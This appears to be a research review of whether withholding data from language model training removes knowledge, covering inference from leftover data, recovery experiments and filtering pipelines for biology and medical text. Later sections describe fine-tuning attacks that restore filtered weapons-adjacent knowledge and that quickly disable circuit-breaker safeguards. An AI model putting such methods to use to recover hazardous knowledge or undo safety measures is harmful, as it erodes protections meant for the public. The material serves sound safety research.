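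Tschantz and colleagues answer that differential privacy doesn't need to assume independent records if we read it as a claim about causes. Changing only Ada's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Changing Ada's genes would also change Byron's genes and therefore his record, so the probability could change by a factor of up to e^(2ε). Both sides in this dispute accept the same theorems. The limit on a record's effect also limits what an observer can infer if the records are independent or the observer already knows all the others, but otherwise it may not.

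In the archive example, the town affects the weights by two routes:

- town → excluded documents → weights
- town → distances → weights

Removing the excluded documents blocks the first route, but the weights still match what those documents contained because the town is a common cause, just as it is for the match between the public file and the audit file. Someone who has never seen the distances may therefore learn the town from the model.

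*Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2016) uses a parameter ν to limit how much an observer can infer. A result can shift the observer's odds between any two values of a person's record by at most a factor of e^ν. If the records are independent, ν equals the differential privacy parameter ε, but it rises to nε if the database contains n identical records, as in group privacy.

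For weaker correlations, the bound depends on the total influence of the other records on each record. If this total is at most 1 − δ for every record, ν is at most 2ε/δ, where δ is unrelated to the failure term in differential privacy. A total of 0.9 would allow ν to reach 20ε. As the total approaches 1, ν/ε can grow without limit, and small changes in the correlations can sometimes have very large effects. The theorem therefore doesn't help with a corpus in which 200 documents name the same town and thousands more give matching distances.

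The causal reading correctly describes what differential privacy proves, but the developer of the archive model needs the limit on inferences. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, warn organizations about this difference. Differential privacy doesn't necessarily hide secrets that many people's data contain, because an analyst could have learned them without any one person's data. A person's genome, for instance, also describes close relatives. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines unlearning with the same restriction, so that it hides only what the removed documents add to the retained ones.

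### Can a fact be random?

The probabilities in the first premise describe an observer who doesn't yet know which town the archive is under. The archive is under one particular town, but treating the fact as having no probabilities would make H(F) zero, and even a model that recited the answer would have no mutual information with it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), a study of unlearning, also uses a random variable for the sensitive content of an answer, such as a detail about an invented author.

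The condition can also do without a probability for each town. Imagine 1,000 versions of the retained corpus, one for each possible town, with distances to match. The weights contain no information about the town if, for all towns t and t′ and every set S of possible weight files,

Pr[θ ∈ S | F = t] = Pr[θ ∈ S | F = t′].

Noninterference varies only the excluded documents. Here the fact varies, and every document that depends on it varies too.

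The objection is more serious for laws of nature. Nobody can say what chemistry textbooks would contain if a toxic molecule had a different formula, so it is unclear which alternative corpora to compare. The number of bits also depends on what the observer already knows. A chemist who has narrowed the formula to two equally likely candidates lacks one bit, while a novice lacks many more. The inequality holds for any starting probabilities, but a precise number of bits means little for such facts.

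### Information that nobody can extract

A corpus can contain a fact that is impractical to extract. Suppose the retained corpus includes a page about the archive, encrypted with a 128-bit key that appears nowhere. Almost certainly, only one key turns the page into readable text. An observer with unlimited computing power could try all 2¹²⁸ keys and read the town's name, so I(F; R) is the full 9.97 bits. But at a billion billion keys per second, trying them all would take about ten trillion years, so a model that had memorized the encrypted page would be of no practical use to anyone looking for the archive.

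A weaker guarantee could cover only realistic attackers. Cryptographers have such guarantees for encrypted messages, based on assumptions about which problems are hard. But they design their ciphers to be hard to break, whereas nobody chose the distances to make the town hard to find. A person with a map and a pair of compasses can find it in minutes, and in some of the experiments in the next section, models made similar inferences on their own. To prove that a corpus of ordinary text is safe, the developer would have to rule out every practical way to infer the fact from the text, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

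### Removing everything that implies the fact

The developer could also delete the distances. That works in the simplest version of the example because no other text gives information about the town. In a real corpus, someone would have to find all the text from which the fact could be inferred.

Designers of military databases called this the inference problem. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues surveyed it for the US National Computer Security Center in *Inference and Aggregation Issues in Secure Database Management Systems*. They explain that such leaks come from the meaning of the information and don't require anyone to break a security mechanism. Sometimes the secret follows strictly from the permitted data. In other cases it follows only with an extra assumption, or the data only make it more likely than the designers can accept. Many researchers simplified the problem by considering only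 what the database contains, but real attackers also use common knowledge and expertise, and can even learn from what is missing.

*Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems* (Su and Ozsoyoglu, 1991) describes a company that pays everyone of the same rank the same salary. It keeps salaries top secret but lets some employees see ranks. Those employees know their own salaries, so they can infer the salary of every colleague with the same rank. To prevent this, the company has to restrict access to ranks as well.

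When a secret can be inferred from several pieces of data together, hiding any one of them blocks that inference. It is harder to block every such inference while hiding as little data as possible. Su and Ozsoyoglu proved that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They still offered an exact method, because most databases have few rules that allow such inferences. A developer with billions of web pages doesn't have a list of those rules.

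Suppose the corpus gives a location's distances from 40 cities, and any three are enough to identify it. To prevent this, the developer must delete all the distances from 38 of the cities. The distances from the other two still narrow the location to ten towns, so removing all information about it requires deleting the distances from all 40.

Losing these documents may not matter much, but freight bills, soil surveys or complaints in a local newspaper about lorries at night could contain other clues. Deleting the newspaper would remove a lot of harmless knowledge about the town. Its absence would also be a clue, unless the developer deleted the newspapers of the other 999 towns as well.

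Bogen and colleagues describe a similar choice for an image generator that should not draw Spiderman. Removing only the copyrighted pictures may not be enough, as with CommonCanvas and Mickey Mouse. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form might work, but would ruin the model for other purposes. A model can also learn facts about people indirectly. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), reports that someone oversees a company's operations and signs its executive decisions are clues to that person's position.

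A developer could add false clues instead of deleting the real ones. Database designers tried this where missing data would reveal a secret. If a ship carries secret cargo, a clerk without clearance may think it is empty and try to load it, and a refusal would reveal the secret. The database can show the clerk a cover story instead, but it must then store different values in the same field for different users. The Purdue University slides quote Dorothy Denning, who helped lead a project at SRI to design such a database. She recalled that the technique "got uglier and uglier", and she left convinced that she would never want to use the system. For the archive, the developer would need equally convincing distances for the other 999 towns, and the model would learn 999 false locations along with the true one.

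## Experiments in which models recover what was withheld

The distances in the archive corpus contain enough information to identify the town, but a model trained on them may never infer it. The information bound is only an upper limit on what can be recovered from the weights. To test how close real models come to that limit, researchers have withheld city names, sentences, chess positions and everything written after a certain year, then checked whether the models could supply what was missing.

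### Cities, coins and functions

A model does out-of-context reasoning when it draws a conclusion from facts spread across its training data, none of which are in the prompt. *Connecting the Dots* tested this ability in five experiments. In the "City 50337" experiment, the researchers replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with random numbers. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known place at least 2,000 km away. They added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't simply match them to figures it had memorized.

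When asked which city a number stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over the five cities and ten training runs. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers also measured how often the model gave the same answers for the other numbers, and it did so much less often.

The other four tasks used more abstract secrets:

- *Functions.* The model saw single inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names. It could then write the formula for most of them, and in a further test even for unusual ones such as x + 883. It had trouble with formulas that both multiply and add, and was only slightly better than the baseline at applying one function to the result of another.
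- *Coins.* The model saw individual coin flips and had to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. Doing this with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The model's stated answers were often wrong, but the probabilities behind them differed enough for the researchers to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 trained models.
- *Parity.* Each example revealed only whether the sum of several hidden bits was odd or even. One such sum reveals nothing about any single bit, just as neither of the two numbers in the previous section revealed the town. The model gave the correct bits an average probability of 80%, where guessing gives 50%.
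- *Mixture of functions.* Each example used one of two functions, and no name linked the examples together. The model did poorly at identifying the pair, though better than chance.

GPT-3.5 did much worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training statements in its prompt instead of training it on them. They concluded that the model had probably worked out the answers during training, rather than by recalling a few statements when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave it. That suggests the ability grows with scale, but the two models may differ in more than size.

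These conditions were unusually favourable to recovery. The fine-tuning data contained only clues, and in four of the tasks a name linked them. In an ordinary corpus, clues are scattered among billions of irrelevant documents. The researchers thought that models of the time were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences needed to recover a dangerous fact. However, they did not let the models reason in writing. A model that can do so might recall three distances in turn and work through the geometry, even if it never made the connection during training.

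Later studies have found more cases of this kind of reasoning. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several by Betley and colleagues. A model fine-tuned on insecure code could then describe its own code as insecure, and a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act in general as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Both models learned a broad trait that every training example shared, so these results provide little evidence about whether a model can recover a precise fact like the name of a town.

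### Deleted sentences that models still complete

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of 350 million to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it continued with exactly the next 25. The 1.6-billion-weight model did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers then deleted these 50-token passages wherever they occurred in the corpus and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

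Most of that 40% doesn't involve any inference. Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for text similar to a few randomly chosen surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one, with just enough differences for the filter to miss them. The 40% also counts only passages that the first model had memorized, which are likely to be the ones with many copies. It would be much lower for a random sample of deleted text.

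When the researchers deleted any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share of passages the model could still complete fell to about 1%. With the weakest filter, the surviving passages included famous quotations, while with the strictest they were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. To confirm this, the researchers gave the surviving passages to GPT-2 and to a model trained on entirely separate web text. These models could also complete more of the survivors when the filter had been stricter. Liu and colleagues found no passage that a model had produced without a near-copy or an obvious pattern to follow.

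In the archive case, a near-duplicate that names the town is a document the filter should have removed, and the town's name can't be inferred from a pattern such as counting. The 40% is therefore evidence that deleting exact matches achieves little, not that models can reconstruct lost facts.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to defeat such filters. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens, including part of a newspaper article and a post about a quantum chip, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones, choosing different tokens to replace each time. No copy contained a long stretch of the original, yet even a model with half a billion weights could recite one of the texts after fine-tuning on its damaged copies. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked in many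 settings, but cutting the text into short pieces surrounded by random tokens mostly failed. Larger models generally did better with the same copies. A search for matching strings can't prove that a corpus lacks a text, because a model can assemble the text from copies that each contain only part of it.

### Chess without checks

A rule of chess offers a cleaner test, because chess software can find every example of it. A player whose king is under attack, or "in check", must move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small models of up to 163 million weights on records of online games, leaving out every game that contained a check. They then gave the models the moves of other games up to the first check.

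The models' first choice among the legal replies matched the human player's move in 65–68% of games. For models of the same size trained on ordinary games, the figure was 68–71%. In a similar test, random choice matched 30% of the time.

This comparison overstates the models' ability because the researchers had already excluded illegal replies. Choosing well among the legal ones takes mostly general chess skill, which a model can learn from any game. Recognizing that a check must be answered is harder. The smallest model put only 57% of its probability on legal moves when a knight gave check, and 39% when blocking was the only legal reply.

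A stricter test used pairs of positions and the same two moves for each pair, with one move legal only on the first board and the other legal only on the second. A model that ignored the board would never get both right. The models trained without checks had learned a good part of the rule without seeing it applied. They preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest, compared with 93–97% for ordinary models.

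Games without checks still contain evidence for the rule. For example, players never move a king onto an attacked square or move away a piece that shields the king. Such positions play the same role as the distances in the archive corpus. To test whether they matter, Marosi and Antal stopped a model from training on them. They estimate that this reduced what the model learned about check from the rest of the games by 63%. Excluding randomly chosen groups of positions reduced it by 33% or 19%, depending on the group's size.

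Learning to answer one kind of check did not help the models answer other kinds. Nobody can block a knight's check, because knights jump over other pieces. After training on 3,072 replies to knight checks, the smallest model put 90% of its probability on legal moves in new knight-check positions. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that share fell from 39% to 35%.

### How much the remaining data teaches

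Marosi and Antal removed whole documents in only some of their experiments. They deleted chess games with checks, and web pages that were about astronomy, in Chinese, or contained the programming language Rust. For the capitals of countries, molecular formulas, nested brackets, the board game Othello and many of the chess tests, they removed only the training signal. The model still read the text as context, but training did not adjust the weights to predict the chosen tokens. A model can learn something from text it reads as context, so the experiments that removed only the signal don't directly show what deletion would achieve. In a chess comparison with the same share of examples remaining, deleting games delayed the skill 78–87% as much as removing the signal did.

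They use these experiments to calculate how much of a skill comes from the rest of the corpus. Let f be the share of the skill's training signal that remains, and compare models that predict everything else equally well. The odds of a correct answer are then

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0),

where odds(1) belongs to a model that received the full signal and odds(0) to one that received none. In chess, these are the odds of a legal escape from check against a move that leaves the king in danger. Marosi and Antal define the corpus support τ by

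odds(0) / odds(1) = τ / (1 + τ).

τ is the ratio of what a model learns about the skill from the rest of the corpus to what the skill's own examples add. If τ is zero, the rest of the corpus contributes nothing.

In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.155 early in training to about 0.0145 later. The odds for a model without the signal were therefore about 13% of an ordinary model's at first, and 1.4% later. If the ordinary model's chance of a legal escape rises from 90% to 99%, its odds rise from 9 to 99. The other model's odds rise only from about 1.2 to 1.4, and its chance from 55% to 59%, so it falls further behind even though it improves. This would explain why Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow.

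The same formula covers an imperfect filter. If the filter misses a share f of the examples, the filtered model's odds are (f + τ)/(1 + τ) times the ordinary model's. For f = 10%, this ratio is 22% early in training and 11% later. As the model improves, its remaining ability therefore depends more on the examples that the filter missed and less on what the rest of the corpus implies.

The formula worked well for check, and fairly well for capitals in a model with seven billion weights. For six other skills, it missed by 0.26 to 1.7 logits (units of log-odds). An error of 1.7 logits makes the predicted odds wrong by a factor of more than five, so a developer would need to test the formula on a new skill before relying on it.

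In one experiment, a model seemed to learn almost nothing about a withheld skill from everything else it had to predict. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters, using the same digit to mark where a ring of atoms opens and where it closes. Cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms, is C1CCCCC1. Marosi and Antal removed the training signal for the closing digits only. Where a ring should have closed, their model added another atom and gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004, even though the rule for closing rings is as regular as the one about check.

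Two training steps after the researchers restored the signal, the probability was 0.36. The model must already have had much of what it needed to recognize the end of a ring, so its near-zero score was a poor measure of how close it was to the skill.

### The price of learning it later

To measure how easily a model relearns, Marosi and Antal restored the missing material and counted the tokens the model needed to reach a fixed level of skill. They divided this count by the number a model of the same size would need from scratch. For Rust, astronomy and Chinese, the level was halfway between the filtered and unfiltered models' accuracy on specialised terms.

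| Withheld skill | What the researchers removed | Relearning cost, relative to training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Answering check, small chess models late in training | Training signal only | At most 0.10–0.78% |
| Country capitals, 7 billion weights, end of training | Training signal only | 1.1% and 1.8% in two runs |
| Rust, 7 billion weights | 97% of Rust text | 2.1% |
| Rust, astronomy and Chinese, 20 to 300 million weights | All labelled documents | 1.9–7.5% in 11 of 12 cases |

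Some of these figures understate the training needed for recovery. The chess figures leave out 50 preparatory steps on other data, and including those steps raises them to 3.1–7.5%. The large Rust model had already trained on about 259,000 tokens of Rust that the filter let through. If these are included, it had used 28% as much Rust text as the unfiltered model needed for the same accuracy. Recognizing terms is also easier than programming. When the researchers restored the Rust text, 18% of the model's sample programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After another 500 million tokens of general text, the figures were 37% and 41%.

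The models needed less training to recover the withheld skill as they improved at everything else. In one run of the seven-billion-weight model, learning the capitals took 15% of the usual tokens when training started from the fourth of six saved versions, 11% from the fifth and 1.8% from the last. The model never reached the required level from the three earliest versions. Marosi and Antal relate the training needed to how far an ordinary model at the same stage exceeds that level. For each additional logit, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, the training needed fell about tenfold in chess and web text and about fourfold for molecules. A filter can therefore leave a better model further behind on the withheld skill, even though that model needs less training to recover it.

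General ability to learn quickly doesn't explain all of this saving. Marosi and Antal also taught the model a false list, with the capitals shuffled among the countries. A model starting from scratch needed only 1.3 times as many tokens to learn the false list as the true one, but the model at the end of training needed 12 times as many, so it had evidently already learned a lot about the true pairs. The researchers had removed the training signal only where a capital came within 128 tokens after its country, so a phrase such as "Paris, the capital of France", where the capital comes first, would still teach the connection. Chess models likewise needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn a scrambled version of the rule about check as for the real one.

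A developer can't tell from a test score how easily a model will relearn a missing skill. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models whose scores on the skill were all close to the minimum. The higher-scoring model was easier to teach in only 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. Their calculation based on logits identified the easier model in 85% of pairs, but it requires an ordinary model for comparison, which a developer who filtered from the start may not have.

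Leaving the data out from the start still made the skill harder to recover than removing it afterwards did. Chess models that had never had the training signal for getting out of check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it, when both started from the same probability of making a legal move.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

A developer can also withhold everything written after a certain date. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes a possible version of this test, in which the model would get only the observations available before relativity and some requirements for a consistent theory.

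In an early attempt, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes the results. Hla told the model about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and about Einstein's thought experiment with a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, however, imitating the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

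Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a larger model, with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They propose testing it on later inventions such as the helicopter and the photocopier but report no results for these. They also tested whether models trained on old text could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, after seeing a few examples in the prompt. The models solved a few problems, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

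Corpora filtered by date also leak, even though a date would seem to be the easiest label for a filter to check. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Levine and colleagues attribute this to documents with wrong dates and to old books with modern introductions or footnotes. They also found that modern AI systems for converting scanned pages to text make fewer errors than older systems but sometimes insert modern information. Another possible source of modern influence was their use of Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it.

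Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to close more of these routes. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes, and built the tokenizer from the old text alone. For fine-tuning, they allowed only answers made of words from a single historical passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the". To check the cutoff, they measured the probability that their model, TypewriterLM (7.24 billion weights), assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1913, while a modern model's probabilities varied little with the date of the event. Averages over many events can confirm that the cutoff had a broad effect, but they would not reveal one isolated leaked fact.

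If a date-limited model states a later discovery, researchers must rule out a leak before they can call it an inference. Failures are also hard to interpret because the models are weak, and a model that struggles with school science is unlikely to discover relativity. Luo and colleagues gave several date-limited models school science questions, usually with four possible answers. A model trained on text up to 1900 got 37% right, TypewriterLM 43% and talkie 56%, while a modern model with four billion weights got 77%.

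Stronger models can't take the same test because their training data includes the answers. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that instructing a modern model to behave as if it knew nothing after a certain date doesn't reliably remove the later knowledge. Disguising the question works better. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a model with 20 billion weights had to pick which of two rival theories reinterpreted the existing one. Its apparent insight was mostly memory, since it chose correctly 87% of the time when the researchers named the theories but only about half the time, no better than chance, when they replaced all the names. It still always got relativity right, because the formula is recognizable under any names.

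Evidence from research on new problems is mixed. *InquiTree* (2026) reports that AI research agents falter on papers published after their training data ends. But Zhang describes how an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. A developer who withholds a fact has to worry that a model will derive it by combining ideas from different documents. A weak date-limited model's failure to find relativity is little evidence of what a much stronger model could derive.

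### Regular knowledge and arbitrary details

In most of the successful recoveries, the withheld knowledge had a regular form and the remaining data implied it many times, as with a coin's bias, a simple formula or the rule about check. The models could also draw on related knowledge. GPT-3.5 could already locate Paris and write x + 14, so it only had to connect a new name to the city or the formula.

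The molecular strings show that regularity in the data isn't enough for a model to recover the rule behind it. Zhang reports another failure, in which Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about their motion, but it produced a different, wrong law for each system instead of the one law they shared.

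None of these experiments shows a model recovering an arbitrary detail that nothing else implied, such as the archive's random door code. If a model states such a detail, Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a surviving copy is a much more likely explanation than inference.

The town falls between these cases. Its name is arbitrary, since no general pattern favours it over the other 999, but thousands of distances are evidence for it. The same was true of the five hidden cities, which GPT-3.5 identified more than half of the time, but those were among the most famous cities in the world. The model's estimates of distances to faraway places were wrong by 283 km on average, which is accurate enough to distinguish Paris from Tokyo but probably not two neighbouring small towns. A better model, with more precise distances and room to calculate in writing, might well identify the town.

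## Filtering the training data

No software can find every document that would help someone make a biological weapon, the way chess software can find every game that contains a check. Developers who want to keep such a subject out of a model therefore have to rely on filters that make mistakes, and most publish few details about them. O'Brien and colleagues described their filter thoroughly and trained models on the filtered text.

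### A filter in two stages

They targeted what they call proxy knowledge, meaning biology that is close to weapons topics but fairly harmless in itself. They started with 24,453 scientific papers on such biology and 66,360 papers on general biology.

The first stage checks each document in the corpus against a keyword list. To build the list, the researchers used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to search 15,231 of the proxy papers for scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. They kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances, which left 6,178 terms. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus without further checks.

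The second stage is a classifier, a smaller language model called ModernBERT that the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It scores each piece of a flagged document from 0 to 1 for how likely that piece is to contain proxy knowledge. If any piece scores above the threshold of 0.0105, the filter discards the whole document.

This choice greatly affects how much text is removed. For the last part of training, the researchers used a smaller collection of higher-quality text. The threshold of 0.0105 removed 5% of the documents in that collection, while a threshold of 0.5 removed 2%. Discarding every document the keyword list flagged removed 9.4%.

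The keyword list alone removed 8.4% of the main corpus of 410 million documents, and the two stages together removed 0.94% at a threshold of 0.5. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents the list flagged were harmless. Many false positives are likely because the list includes terms as general as "bioinformatics".

The full two-stage filter used only 0.83% as much computation as training one model, and about half of that went into writing synthetic examples for the classifier. The researchers needed these because their labelled examples were almost all scientific papers. They had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles so that the classifier would learn to recognize the same knowledge in other forms.

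### Counting the misses

The keyword list had a miss rate of about 2% on papers the researchers had set aside for testing, including rewritten ones. A second test added web documents, and the miss rate was 1.8%. But the researchers had picked those documents from ones the list had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the list misses web pages that explain the same biology in everyday words.

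If one in 200 documents in the main corpus contained proxy knowledge, the list would miss about 41,000 of them even at a 2% miss rate.

A good test score doesn't guarantee a good filter either. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet harmful and harmless exam questions. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of harmful documents it catches with the share of documents it flags that are harmful, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

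Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues tried the small classifier alone and a two-step filter that combined it with an instructed classifier. The small classifier worked, but with the two-step filter, the finished model did slightly better on weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered text. They suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones used in the test.

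### What is proved and what is measured

Once the filter's rules are fixed, noninterference holds for the documents it catches, whatever its miss rate. This means that replacing a rejected document with another that the filter would also reject does not affect the trained model.

Even this guarantee has gaps in the pipeline of O'Brien and colleagues. They filtered a corpus that had already been deduplicated, and deduplication may have removed a harmless document because it closely matched one that the filter later rejected. They also reused the tokenizer of earlier models, so the filter had no effect on its vocabulary. A model is unlikely to learn much biology through either gap.

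The proof doesn't show how much biology the model still knows. To find out, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering, and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. A model can score well on many of these questions without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other models all correctly answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions when given only the answer options.

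The researchers removed those 405 questions. They also made a completion version, in which the model isn't shown the options together and the score depends on which answer it assigns the highest probability.

| Training text | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Completion (1,076 questions) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
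| Keyword list, then both stages for the last part of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The high average in the last row comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. But the general tests suggest that removing more than 8% of the documents did little harm.

The model in the second row did no better than chance on the completion questions, but this doesn't establish that it had learned none of the answers. With 1,076 questions, luck can move the score by two or three percentage points, so a model could have learned 29 of the answers and still score 24.4% if it was unlucky in guessing the rest. The score is also an average over only the questions that someone thought to include, so a model could have learned the archive's town and still score at chance on a thousand questions about other buried archives.

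A score above chance is just as hard to interpret. Both filtered models scored about ten points above chance on multiple choice, which could reflect leftover knowledge or skill at spotting plausible answers. On the 405 questions the researchers removed, these models still scored 49% and 57%. But unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. When the researchers trained one model of each kind on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, each gained only two points.

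### Training the filtered models on the missing papers

A person who downloads a filtered model can try to teach it what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning their models on 305 million tokens of proxy papers, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one, though later experiments have challenged this result. They also tested unfiltered models with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning quickly disabled this safeguard, even when the new text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on those articles did not affect the filtered models' biology scores.

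O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to put together.

The researchers also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the proxy papers with errors, then mixed the results into the last part of training. These false papers often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because even false biology taught the models enough vocabulary to guess well. The researchers also suspect that papers corrupted one at a time did not teach the models a consistent set of false beliefs.

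### Hiding words instead of documents

If a travel article contains one paragraph about malaria, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford compared document filtering with hiding only the medical tokens when they removed medical knowledge from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

To do that, they needed a label for every token. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. In an existing model, they found 600 features that responded to medical text. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly to it, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response. This meant the whole phrase "insert the catheter" could be labelled, not just "catheter". Labelling an entire corpus this way was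 too slow, so they used the labels to train a small classifier, whose output differed from the original labels on about 11% of tokens.

The 7,000-fold figure for the largest model came from hiding tokens. Discarding whole documents set back its progress in medicine only about 30-fold, measured in computing power, even though the document classifier had the better F1 score (0.94 against 0.89). Working with smaller units mattered more than classifier accuracy, because a token filter can hide a medical sentence in an otherwise harmless page while keeping the rest.

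Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that the filter misses. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective.

The filtered models also answered medical questions correctly only about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Yet their weights still contained information about medicine. A simple classifier attached to a filtered model could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as one attached to an unfiltered model. This remaining information is useful to a developer who wants the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model with hidden tokens refused medical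 questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

The two versions of token filtering give different guarantees. Loss masking, used in many of the chess experiments, removes only the training signal, so the model still reads the medical tokens as context. This violates noninterference, because the tokens affect what the model learns from the words that follow. The second version replaces each medical token with a marker, so the model never reads the token itself, but the markers still reveal the medical phrase's position and length. The classifier's decision about each token also depends on the surrounding text, so changing one hidden word can change which other words are hidden.

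Rathi and Radford tested relearning by fine-tuning their largest filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. Compared with a model from which an unlearning method had removed medicine after training, this took 1.5 times as many tokens when documents had been discarded, 3 times as many with loss masking and 13 times as many when tokens had been replaced. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, which was more than ten times as resistant as safeguards added after training. The two studies used different subjects, models and safeguards, so neither ratio applies to filtering in general.

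### The cost to neighbouring subjects

A broader filter removes more of the evidence that implies a fact, but it also removes more harmless knowledge. For example, discarding every document that mentions the archive would remove the distances along with the 200 excluded documents.

A filter for weapons knowledge is more likely to remove ordinary chemistry and biology than other harmless material. Chen and colleagues found this to be the main drawback of an overly strict filter, so they looked for a threshold that would avoid it. At the threshold they chose, the model showed no significant loss in science, general knowledge, mathematics, code or prose, but its accuracy on weapons questions fell only from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic reported this as a 33% reduction, measured against the unfiltered model's margin of 8.7 points above chance. The model was medium-sized, and the results don't show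 how much a stronger one would lose.

Rathi and Radford likewise found a small loss in biology and none in more distant subjects. They also varied the share of all tokens they hid from 3% to 50%. Hiding more tokens removed more medical knowledge but made the models worse at everything else, and larger models compensated better for the lost text. They concede that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with many legitimate uses, but consider it safer while safeguards added after training remain weak. A developer could release a filtered model to the public and train a second version on the missing text for approved users.

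### Proteins with accurate labels

Filters for web text miss some documents, and the documents they keep may imply what the filters removed. Experiments on proteins come closer to separating these two problems, because biological databases record which organism each protein comes from.

Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences, written as strings of letters, much as other language models learn from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Some developers have already left viral data out of training for safety. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The training data for the public version of ESM3, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins.

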